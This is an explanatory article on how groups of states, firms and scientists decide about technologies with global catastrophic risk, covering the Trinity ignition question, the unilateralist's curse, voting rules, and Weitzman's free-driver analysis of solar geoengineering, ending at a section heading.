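# Collective decisions about technologies that could cause a global catastrophe

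## Why do some technologies force one decision on everyone?

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Some technologies carry such a risk no matter who uses them or where, so a laboratory, company or government that goes ahead exposes people who had no part in the choice. Several fields address how a world of many states and firms should make these choices. Social choice theory studies how the votes or judgments of many people become one choice, game theory studies what actors do when each one's result depends on what the others do, and international law deals with the obligations states can place on one another. The first clear case of such a choice arose in the American atomic bomb project, three years before the first bomb exploded.

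### The ignition question

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a nuclear explosion would create heat unprecedented on Earth. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the concern that the heat from a single test might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water, which would spread around the planet. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret.

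The physicists then calculated whether the fire could spread. For that to happen, nitrogen nuclei fusing in a heated region of air would have to release energy faster than the region lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, put the probability very low. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the project could not strictly rule ignition out when it set off the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945. A year later, Teller and two colleagues wrote the argument up in a secret report. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) quotes the report's closing call for further work as though it came before the test,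 but Teller and his colleagues were still asking for better experimental foundations after the bomb had gone off. Measurements at an Oak Ridge accelerator in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

Those involved later disagreed about how seriously anyone had taken the risk that the 1945 atomic test would end the world. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a 1991 interview in which Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it never crossed his mind at the test. In a comment published with the interview, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the question and played down the concern of 1945. He notes that Teller asked for a new calculation from first principles as late as 1951. Compton seems to have set a numerical limit. According to Horgan, he told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that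 he approved the test once the odds came out slightly below one in three million. Other retellings of the same interview give three in a million, which is nine times as high. If either version is right, one man decided for everyone what chance of ending the world was acceptable.

Bethe was right about the physics. Ord objects to the procedure, because wartime secrecy kept outside reviewers away from the calculations, the scientists had reasons to want a reassuring answer, and arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, should have judged whether the checking was thorough enough. He also doubts that the checking was as reliable as its result suggests. In 1954 the Los Alamos scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons for the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test and got three times that, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert contributed more energy than the intended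 fuel. The comparison is loose, since the ignition argument used pessimistic assumptions throughout and a yield forecast does not. Still, the same laboratory made a large error on a problem it had studied for longer and with better data.

### A risk that nobody can decline

People and countries can decide for themselves whether to take most risks. A nervous passenger can stay off an aeroplane, and a country can ban a drug that its neighbours permit. But nobody could opt out of the risk that the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, would ignite the atmosphere, because everyone shares one atmosphere. A farmer in Brazil was as exposed as the engineers at the site and could do nothing to reduce the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives a small-scale example. A taxi driver held up at a rising bridge asks the passengers whether to jump the gap,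 which would save five minutes at a 1% probability of killing everyone in the car. The car cannot jump for one passenger and wait for another, so the same decision applies to everyone inside.

It also does little good for one capable actor to hold back if others go ahead. Ord observes that if Teller's fear had been correct, a secret German bomb would have triggered the disaster just as an American one would. German physicists had a similar worry that a fission reaction might continue without limit. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether they could control such a reaction with absolute certainty, and getting no final answer. Two governments at war were each working towards the power to make this decision for both sides and for all the neutral countries.

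Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for civilization's decision whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded but might end civilization if it failed. His first example is Trinity. His second is the radio message that the astronomer Frank Drake and colleagues composed in 1974 for the Arecibo observatory to send to a star cluster 25,000 light years away. No one knows whether contact with another civilization would help or harm humanity, and a reply would arrive about 50,000 years after the message was sent. Among technologies still in development, he discusses artificial general intelligence and injecting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles would cool the planet, but if a war or a pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already struggling with that first disaster.

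Baum thinks the answer to the dilemma depends on how large the risk is and how bad life would be without the technology. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A comfortable person would refuse, but someone who is broke and has an illness they cannot afford to treat might reasonably play. The comparison is harder to apply to a whole planet, because the comfortable and the desperate would face the same risk and have to make the same choice. It also treats civilization as a single decision-maker, but none existed in the two historical cases, where small groups of specialists took the step.

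### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard account of how a shared result can depend on what each actor does. Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* later applied it to global problems. Here, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* actors, and *X* is the result they all share.

In the simplest case the efforts add up, so *X* is the sum of the *x*'s. Cutting greenhouse gases works this way because a tonne cut in any country has the same effect, and a country that does nothing makes the result worse but doesn't cancel the other countries' cuts. *X* is the minimum when the weakest effort determines the result. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident maintains the dike along his own land, so the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Eradicating a disease works the same way, since one country where it persists can reinfect the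 others. *X* is the maximum when the largest single effort determines the result. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, one state that deflected it would save everyone, even if the others did nothing.

A dangerous technology combines the last two patterns. Use follows the asteroid pattern, because one actor using the technology is enough to expose the world to the danger. Restraint follows the dike pattern, because the world is protected only if every capable actor refrains. Barrett puts such problems in a class of their own, mutual restraint, in which actors have to agree on what nobody will do. These problems are harder than the dike in one respect, because an actor who uses a risky technology usually expects good to come of it, whereas no islander wants to let the sea in.

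The chance that every actor refrains falls as the number of capable actors grows. If each independently refrains with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them refrain is about 90% with ten actors (0.99¹⁰) and about 37% with a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰). Keeping the number of capable actors small can therefore do as much for safety as making each of them more careful. The physical difficulty of building an atomic bomb helped keep that number small. At its peak the American project employed a thousandth of the country's population, by Ord's figures, and separating the two forms of uranium took about 60% of its budget.

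The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, the world has limited capacity for preventive policing and global governance, and actors have widely differing motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. One kind of black ball is a technology that people use in good faith but that has a ruinous hidden danger, as if a nuclear explosion had ignited the atmosphere. This case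 is the most instructive for collective decisions because it involves no malice. Bostrom also asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Such "easy nukes" would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, some of whom would want it. He also considers weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and activities that each do slight damage but add up to ruin. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. His remedies are much stronger policing and global governance, but the economist Robin Hanson objects that a world under one authority has a single point of failure.

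### A hundred decision-makers

Imagine a technology that brings everyone a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 99 if it is not. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at *p* expects (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 99 = 1 − 100*p* from going ahead and 0 from refraining. The two are equal at *p* = 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. This is the break-even probability, above which going ahead is worse in expectation than refraining. For any benefit *B* and loss *L*, it equals *B*/(*B* + *L*), so it shrinks towards zero as the loss grows.

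The formula also shows what values a threshold implies. If Compton's limit of three in a million was a break-even probability, he valued the loss at about 333,000 times the benefit of having the bomb. A limit of one in three million would imply about 3 million times. Baum allows that one might think no chance of losing civilization is small enough to accept, which in effect sets *L* at infinity.

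Suppose a hundred people have the power to use a technology. They all want the best for everyone, and they agree on how large the benefit and the loss would be. They disagree only about the odds.

| Decision-makers | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of going ahead | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | +0.95 | proceed |
| 60 | 2% | −1 | refrain |
| 30 | 10% | −9 | refrain |

Ninety of the hundred think going ahead would be a mistake, and thirty of those think it would be a grave one. The technology goes ahead anyway, because any one of the ten optimists can use it without asking the others. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a risky action alone, it tends to happen too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. The ten may still be right. If the true risk is 0.05%, refusing the technology deprives everyone of an expected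 gain of 0.95, and the table doesn't show whose estimate is best.

The hundred lack a decision rule, a procedure that turns the judgments or votes of many into one choice for all. Voting rules differ mainly in their quota, the share of votes that a proposal needs in order to pass. A quota above one half requires a supermajority. A quota of 100% requires unanimity, which gives each member a veto, the power to block a proposal that all the others support. If the hundred voted on whether to proceed, the proposal would get ten votes and fail under any quota above 10%. Leaving everyone free to act has the same effect as setting the quota at a single vote.

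The outcome also depends on the status quo, meaning what happens if the group reaches no decision. When a bill fails in a parliament, the old law stays in force. When a hundred actors who can each use a technology fail to agree about it, each remains free to use it, just as if they had voted to allow it. A veto therefore protects whichever side the status quo already favours. One pessimist can stop the technology if its use requires everyone's permission, but if a ban requires everyone's agreement, one optimist can block the ban and then use the technology. Governments are closer to the second position, since the principle of state consent holds that international law binds a state only to rules it has accepted.

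Someone would have to change that starting point before the ninety could prevail, and the example leaves most of what they would need unexplained. There would have to be a reason why these hundred people should have the votes, and not the billions who share the exposure. They would also need a rule for turning their estimates into a choice. If the quota of votes needed to proceed is low, a few optimists can commit everyone, and if it is high, a few pessimists can deny everyone a real benefit. And if the vote goes 90 to 10 against, something still has to keep the ten from going ahead.

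## What goes wrong when anyone who is able to act may act?

In the example of the hundred decision-makers, ten optimists committed everyone to a technology that the other ninety thought was a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a large enough group will usually include someone this far from the general view, even if every member is competent, unbiased and well-meaning. In one of the paper's imagined cases, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. The global average temperature falls by almost 1°.

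### The model

Suppose that each of *N* actors can carry out a project alone, and that they all want what is best for everyone. The project's true value to the common good, *V*, may be positive or negative and is the same whoever acts. Nobody knows *V*, but each actor has an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another. An actor goes ahead if her estimate is above zero.

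Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the project is harmful, so that *V* is negative, an actor rightly holds back when her error is no larger than −*V*, which has probability *F*(−*V*). Because the errors are independent, all *N* actors hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then *F*(1) is about 0.84, and a lone actor wrongly carries out a project with *V* = −1 about 16% of the time. The table gives the probability for larger groups and for a project twice as harmful.

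| Number of actors | Someone goes ahead, *V* = −1 | Someone goes ahead, *V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% |

If a project has value *V* = −2, 98% of individuals would recognize it as harmful, but in a group of a hundred there is a 90% chance that at least one would carry it out. This probability approaches 1 as the group size *N* grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong an actor can be and the project is so harmful that even the largest possible error would not make it look beneficial.

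Good projects are rarely missed. If *V* = +1, five actors miss the opportunity only if all five badly underestimate its value, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Individuals in the model are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the group leans heavily towards action because the highest estimate determines whether it acts. As a group grows, the average of many independent estimates moves closer to the truth, which is the idea behind the jury theorems on majority voting, while the highest estimate moves further away. The highest estimate is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the true value with five actors, and about 2.5 with a hundred.

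Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The country had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have brought them in. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Austin also wanted something to hunt, so he was not acting purely for the common good. The physicist Joseph Rotblat came closer to doing so. He realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues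 think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

### Auctions and vetoes

Auctions have the same structure. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land, and the oil under it is worth the same to all of them. Each company estimates the value, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) lists studies that found it in sales of mineral rights and book publication rights and in baseball's market for free agents. Unlike the winning bidder, which loses its own money, the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors imposes the loss on everyone.

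A careful bidder avoids overpaying by asking what the land would be worth if everyone else had valued it less than she did, and lowering her bid accordingly. People often fail to do this. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which participants made an offer for an object whose value only the seller knew. The seller accepted if the offer was high enough, so acceptance was a sign that the object was worth less than the buyer might have hoped. In one version, a buyer who took this into account would offer 3.00 and one who ignored it would offer 3.56. Participants offered more than 3.56. In another version, ignoring the sign would lead a buyer to offer too little, 0.81 instead of 1.00, and participants offered less than 0.81. In both versions, participants seem to have overlooked what the seller's acceptance implied about the object's value. Being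 too keen to buy would not explain the low offers in the second version.

The curse also works in reverse. If any one actor can veto a project, fewer harmful projects go ahead, but too many good ones are blocked. The outcome then depends on the lowest estimate, and five actors would block a project with *V* = +1 in 58% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but members usually defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements on the grounds that it would hinder peace talks.

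### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and could each carry out or block a project alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, to the point where, if everyone in that position did the same, the group would be expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. The principle does not specify how to reach that point.

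The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann implies that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't disagree. But real people start from different assumptions and often still disagree after hearing the same facts. The actors also may not know who else is able to act. And sharing information can itself be the dangerous act, for example if scientists accidentally made HIV transmissible through the air and had to decide whether to publish.

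An actor who can't consult the others can still raise her threshold for acting, just as a careful bidder lowers her bid. Suppose that the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that everyone knows this. A lone actor should then go ahead on any estimate above zero. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas calculate in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that if there are two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if there are four, at least 1.

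To see where the last figure comes from, suppose one of four actors has an estimate of exactly 1. Errors vary as much as true values do, so on average half of her estimate is error, and from her estimate alone she should expect a value of 0.5. But her choice makes a difference only if the other three hold back, meaning their estimates were all below 1. Taking that into account lowers her expectation to zero. If all four actors use a threshold of 1, the chance that they carry out a project with *V* = −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, but the chance that they miss a project with *V* = +1 rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

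Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation, which requires knowing how many others could act and how reliable their estimates are. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, suggests cruder precautions, such as demanding more confidence than usual before acting and asking critics to look for flaws. Reducing errors helps a good deal when there are many actors. If ten groups each independently judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all ten get it right is about 35%. If outside criticism raised their accuracy to 97%, the chance would be about 74%.

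Actors can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic actor will remove the bias. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, they point out, because height is unrelated to optimism. If one of the hundred decision-makers, chosen at random, decided for all of them, the technology would go ahead 10% of the time instead of always.

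More realistically, the actors can follow existing laws and customs. After some people thought two studies could help in making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. Where no suitable rule exists, the actors can make one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. National laws help less with global risks, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is also the most likely to permit it.

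The actors can also vote. If they can't communicate, each can imagine the vote and go ahead only if she thinks a majority would agree. Imagining the vote helps even if people overestimate how widely others share their views, as long as the most optimistic realize that their view is unusual. Bostrom and colleagues assume that only those able to carry out the project would vote, though they acknowledge there may be good reasons to include everyone it affects.

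They compare the expected results of several rules for five actors and find that a majority vote does almost as well as someone who knew the project's true value could. Under their assumptions, the following are the error rates for a harmful project and for one that would do an equal amount of good.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful project (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good project (*V* = +1) does not go ahead |
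|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One actor, picked in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each requires an estimate of at least 1.14 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The five average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone may block | 0.01% | 58% |

Averaging does best because it reflects how strongly each actor feels, whereas a vote counts only which side she is on. But a vote is easier to carry out, and one wildly wrong estimate can't determine the result. Even requiring just two of the five actors to support the harmful project, rather than one, would cut the chance that it is carried out from 58% to 18%.

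These figures count the two mistakes equally. But wrongly going ahead with a technology that could cause a catastrophe may be far worse than missing a benefit, which is a reason to require more than a simple majority.

### Actors who already allow for the curse

The 58% figure assumes that actors take their own estimates at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post that applies a 1998 result by the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argues that rational actors would not. For example, fifteen scientists might each be able to publish a dangerous discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding. If everyone with a favourable impression published, a discovery that should be withheld would be published about 99% of the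 time.

But suppose that one scientist with a favourable impression thinks this through. Her decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they would all have published on a favourable impression, their silence means that fourteen people of equal judgement think publication is harmful, so she should stay silent too. If everyone reasons like this, however, nobody publishes, whatever their impression. She then learns nothing from the others' silence and should go back to trusting her own impression.

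If the scientists all use the same strategy and still take their impressions into account, the only stable strategy is partly random. A scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time and otherwise stays silent. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, and a useful one remains unpublished about 18% of the time. Adding more scientists barely changes these numbers, so rational actors avoid the worst feature of the curse, which is that disaster becomes almost certain as the group grows. They still do much worse than they would by voting, which would bring both error rates below 2%.

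Some evidence suggests that people reason this way when they have practice or have money at stake. The post cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms' bids in federal auctions were impressively rational. It also cites a mock jury experiment in which individuals responded to the effects of a unanimity rule roughly as the theory predicts, although the theory was worse at predicting the juries' verdicts.

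The model also assumes that errors are independent, but experts who read the same papers and use the same methods will often make the same mistakes. If half the variance in each actor's error is common to all five, the chance that someone carries out the project with *V* = −1 falls from 58% to about 41%. Voting also becomes less useful, because the chance that a majority wrongly approves the project rises from 3% to about 11%. If the errors were identical, both figures would be 16%, the same as for a single actor, because all five would make the same decision.

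Correlation between actors' estimates may reduce the problem less for the rarest disasters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on such events, so estimates depend heavily on the choice of model and different actors can reach very different conclusions.

The actors may also differ in ability, which the model leaves out. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that this makes matters worse, because people with poor judgement are more likely both to go ahead when they shouldn't and to carry out the project badly. People also tend to overrate their own ideas, so the person who comes up with a project may be the least able to see its flaws.

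### A direct experimental test

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, on how people behave in this situation. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Others were games in which members of the public could win money. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer model based on one of these games, describes the game's rules. A group had to open one of two boxes, only one of which held a reward. Each player received a private hint about which box held the reward and knew how reliable the hint was. The group opened Box A unless at least one player chose to impose Box B on everyone.

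Lewis and colleagues found that people usually imposed their choice too often. Many imposed a choice that looked only slightly better than the alternative based on their own information, even though others might have known more. This is close to how actors behave in the original model. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from a choice that looked good to them. This reluctance reduced the tendency to act too often when only a few people could impose the choice and they knew that the stakes were high.

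Decisions about catastrophic technology often fit that description, since there may be few actors and the stakes are enormous. The curse may therefore be weaker there than the formula suggests. But relying on this would be risky, because participants in a game know its rules, whereas a laboratory may not know how many others could take the same step. Someone convinced that a technology is safe also has little reason to worry about being blamed for a disaster.

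### The case for acting alone

History poses the most serious challenge to the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not have been better off if everyone had followed it, since mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so he would have lost a vote. In the 2013 version they also consider Galileo, who by the same reasoning should perhaps have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation."

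*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, goes further, adding the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. According to the post, society already discourages people from acting alone in many ways, including peer pressure, loyalty, lawsuits and prison, and a general principle of conformity would only add to them. Where particular caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the post argues that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) similarly notes that people often distrust unilateral action even when it seems to do good, as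 with billionaire philanthropy.

Several of these cases don't fit the model, which assumes that people share a goal and disagree only about how to achieve it. Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals. A commenter on the post makes the same point about Ellsberg, since many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Petrov's case is closer to a veto, because he stopped a warning from going further. It supports giving people the power to halt a catastrophe, which is different from the power to risk one.

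Bostrom and colleagues also reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed, and that a vote on Ellsberg's leak could have included the public, who might have supported it. They suggest two reasons why acting alone might have worked out well in the past even if it was usually unwise. One is luck. Many separate decisions to press ahead with science may have amounted to a single large bet on progress that happened to pay off, in which case the principle still makes sense today. The other is that people used to defer far too much to authority, and the curse offset that bias. If the bias is still strong, removing the curse alone would make things worse. They think it has probably weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first.

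The historical record also can't include a unilateral act that ended civilization, because nobody would be left to write about it. The mavericks in the usual examples could have been wrong without causing such a disaster. Some commenters on the forum post therefore argue that past experience is a poor guide to technologies with global and irreversible effects, while another objects that people in every age could have claimed that their own technology was different. A further commenter proposes a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Under that rule, Galileo could have defended his theory freely. The distinction between thinking and acting is harder to apply when publishing an idea is itself the dangerous act, as with a method for making a virus more contagious.

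Armstrong accepts the argument of Bostrom and colleagues but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think are worthless, because society benefits from the few that succeed. He also thinks a single city is unlikely to start a geoengineering project against the wishes of the rest of the world, even though many cities could afford one, because countries are used to negotiating over such matters.

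These safeguards developed in response to past problems, so Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where there has been little experience to learn from. He names rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. For rare disasters, his example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. For poor regulation, his example is leaded petrol, which governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control. He wrote in 2016 that future AI belongs in all three categories. The drug researcher can be wrong without harming patients because someone else will check her work before the drug reaches them. When an actor's first attempt could cause a global catastrophe, a check offers this protection only if it comes before the attempt.

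Better coordination within a group can, however, harm people outside it. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by pulling out. If each defers to the group, the cartel survives and the public suffers. The principle of conformity is meant for people who are trying to serve the common good, but the bosses might believe they are doing so too.

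## What if the minority gains from the risk?

The ten optimists who went ahead against the wishes of the other ninety were trying to serve the common good, so the result was bad only if they had misjudged the odds. Suppose instead that all hundred decision-makers correctly put the probability of catastrophe at 2%, but ten of them own the technology and would each make an extra profit of 3 if it worked. Going ahead is still worth −1 to each of the other ninety, as before, but it is worth 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 99, or about +1.9, to each owner. An owner expects to gain as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 4/(4 + 99), or nearly 4%, while the others expect to gain only if it is below 1%.

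Sharing evidence or averaging estimates doesn't help here, because the owners haven't made a mistake. They also have no reason to defer to a majority whose interests differ from theirs. They go ahead and gain about 19 in total, while the ninety lose 90.

### The free driver

Economists usually worry that countries will do too little about a shared problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country would like the others to do it. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes the opposite problem. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cost so little that a country with a medium-sized economy could cool the whole planet by itself. Weitzman cites an estimate that offsetting the warming projected for this century would cost about $8 billion a year. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar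 effect, lowering the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

Countries would want different amounts of cooling. Bangladesh might want a lot if the sea were flooding its land, and so might India if heat and a changing monsoon were damaging its crops. Others might worry more about how the particles would affect their rainfall or the ozone layer. If any country can add particles and none can easily cancel their effect, the level rises until the country that wants the most cooling is satisfied. Weitzman calls this country the free driver. It need not have misjudged the benefits, unlike the nation in Bostrom and colleagues' example that cooled the planet after overestimating them.

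Private companies may have a similar motive. *Profit-seeking solar geoengineering exemplifies broader risks of market-based climate governance* (Surprise, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) describes a start-up that releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits."

### Voting on the level

Weitzman looks for the level of cooling that does the least total harm. Suppose that each person has a preferred level, that every unit above it costs them *a*, and that every unit below it costs them *b*. Now raise the level slightly. People who already had enough lose *a* per unit, and people who wanted more gain *b*. If a share *q* of the population wanted more, the increase reduces the total loss when

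*qb* > (1 − *q*)*a*, or *q* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The best level is therefore the highest one that at least a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the population wants to reach or exceed. Voting can find this level if raising it requires that share of the votes and lowering it requires only the remaining share, *b*/(*a* + *b*). When the two costs are equal, this is simple majority voting. Weitzman thinks that too much cooling would probably be more dangerous than too little, and "somewhat arbitrarily" assumes that it is three times as costly. Raising the level then takes 75% of the votes, and lowering it takes 25%.

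For example, suppose that thirty of a hundred voters want no cooling, sixty want level 2 and ten want level 10.

| Level | Voters who want at least this much | Total loss if *a* = 3, *b* = 1 | Total loss if *a* = *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 70 | 260 | 140 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,340 | 780 |

Without a rule, the ten impose level 10. A simple majority would choose level 2, which is best if too much and too little cooling are equally harmful. If too much is three times as harmful, no cooling is best, and the 75% rule produces that result because level 2 has only seventy supporters. Level 10 is by far the worst of the three levels in both cases.

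The result is the same whatever the starting level. If the level were already 2, the thirty who want none would have enough votes to bring it down to 0. An ordinary supermajority rule, which requires 75% for a change in either direction, would leave it at 2. Voters also can't gain by exaggerating, even if they coordinate, because the result depends on how many people want more, not on how much more they want.

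Ignoring how much people want is also the rule's main weakness. The derivation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for everyone and stay constant however far the level is from a person's ideal. Suppose the ten who want level 10 are facing ruin, so each missing unit adds 30 to their loss instead of 1. Level 10 then has the lowest total loss of the three, but the vote still produces no cooling. Weitzman acknowledges that his result depends on this assumption and that he can't strongly justify it.

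The right ratio of *a* to *b* is also hard to establish. A ratio of two to one would imply a quota of two thirds, and four to one would imply 80%. Meier and Traeger (2026) note that economic models tend to show large benefits from solar geoengineering, but that the results depend heavily on assumptions about its damage, which is very uncertain. Weitzman would like countries to settle the ratio at a constitutional convention, before any of them knows whether it will be a free driver.

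He imagines a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive that could penalize countries for disobeying, and a court. He admits he has no good answer to why a country that could act alone would join. His one modest reason for hope is that the countries would only have to agree on a level, whereas an agreement to cut emissions also has to settle who pays for what.

### Cooling games in the laboratory

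*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) turned Weitzman's free-driver problem into a game for 144 students in Bologna. The students played in teams of two and had to agree on each decision. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In every round, each team received 150 tokens and could buy up to 15 units of "production" at 4 tokens each. Each team had an ideal total of 2, 6 or 10 units, and lost 10 tokens for each unit by which its group's total production missed that ideal. Teams played ten rounds in groups of two teams, then fifteen rounds in groups of six, with two teams for each ideal.

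A group of six earns the most, 716 tokens per round, when the total is 6. But a team whose ideal is 10 gains 10 tokens from every unit up to that point and pays only 4 to produce one, so the predicted total is 10, with group earnings of 620. The students came close to this prediction, with an average total of 9.8 and group earnings at 82% of the maximum. Teams that wanted 10 did 86% of the production. They earned 115 tokens per round, compared with 109 for the teams that wanted 6 and 70 for those that wanted 2. A majority vote, which these teams did not have, would have chosen a total of 6.

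In half of the sessions, teams could also buy negative units, which represented measures to warm the planet back up. The other teams could use these to counter the free driver. In theory, the teams at the two extremes would buy as many opposing units as they could, and the middle teams would bring the total to 6. The group would get the right temperature but spend so much on opposing units that it would earn only about two thirds of the maximum.

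The average total was indeed 5.97, but the groups earned only 34% of the maximum. The total was exactly 6 in about 4% of rounds, zero or less in 23%, and 15 or more in 16%. Average earnings were lower than without counter-measures for all three kinds of team, falling to 33 tokens for those that wanted 2, 67 for those that wanted 6 and 23 for those that wanted 10, so the former free drivers now earned the least.

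Groups lost 22% of the maximum to wasted effort and 44% to missing the best total. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams held back from extreme moves to avoid escalation, which made it harder for others to predict the total. The swings shrank with practice but never disappeared. They were much less of a problem in groups of two, which lost 8% to them.

Governments can talk to one another, which the teams could not, and fear of military retaliation might deter a free driver. But a real attempt to warm the planet back up would have side effects that the game left out. The experiment gives little reason to think countries could rely on counter-measures instead of an agreement.

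### Races

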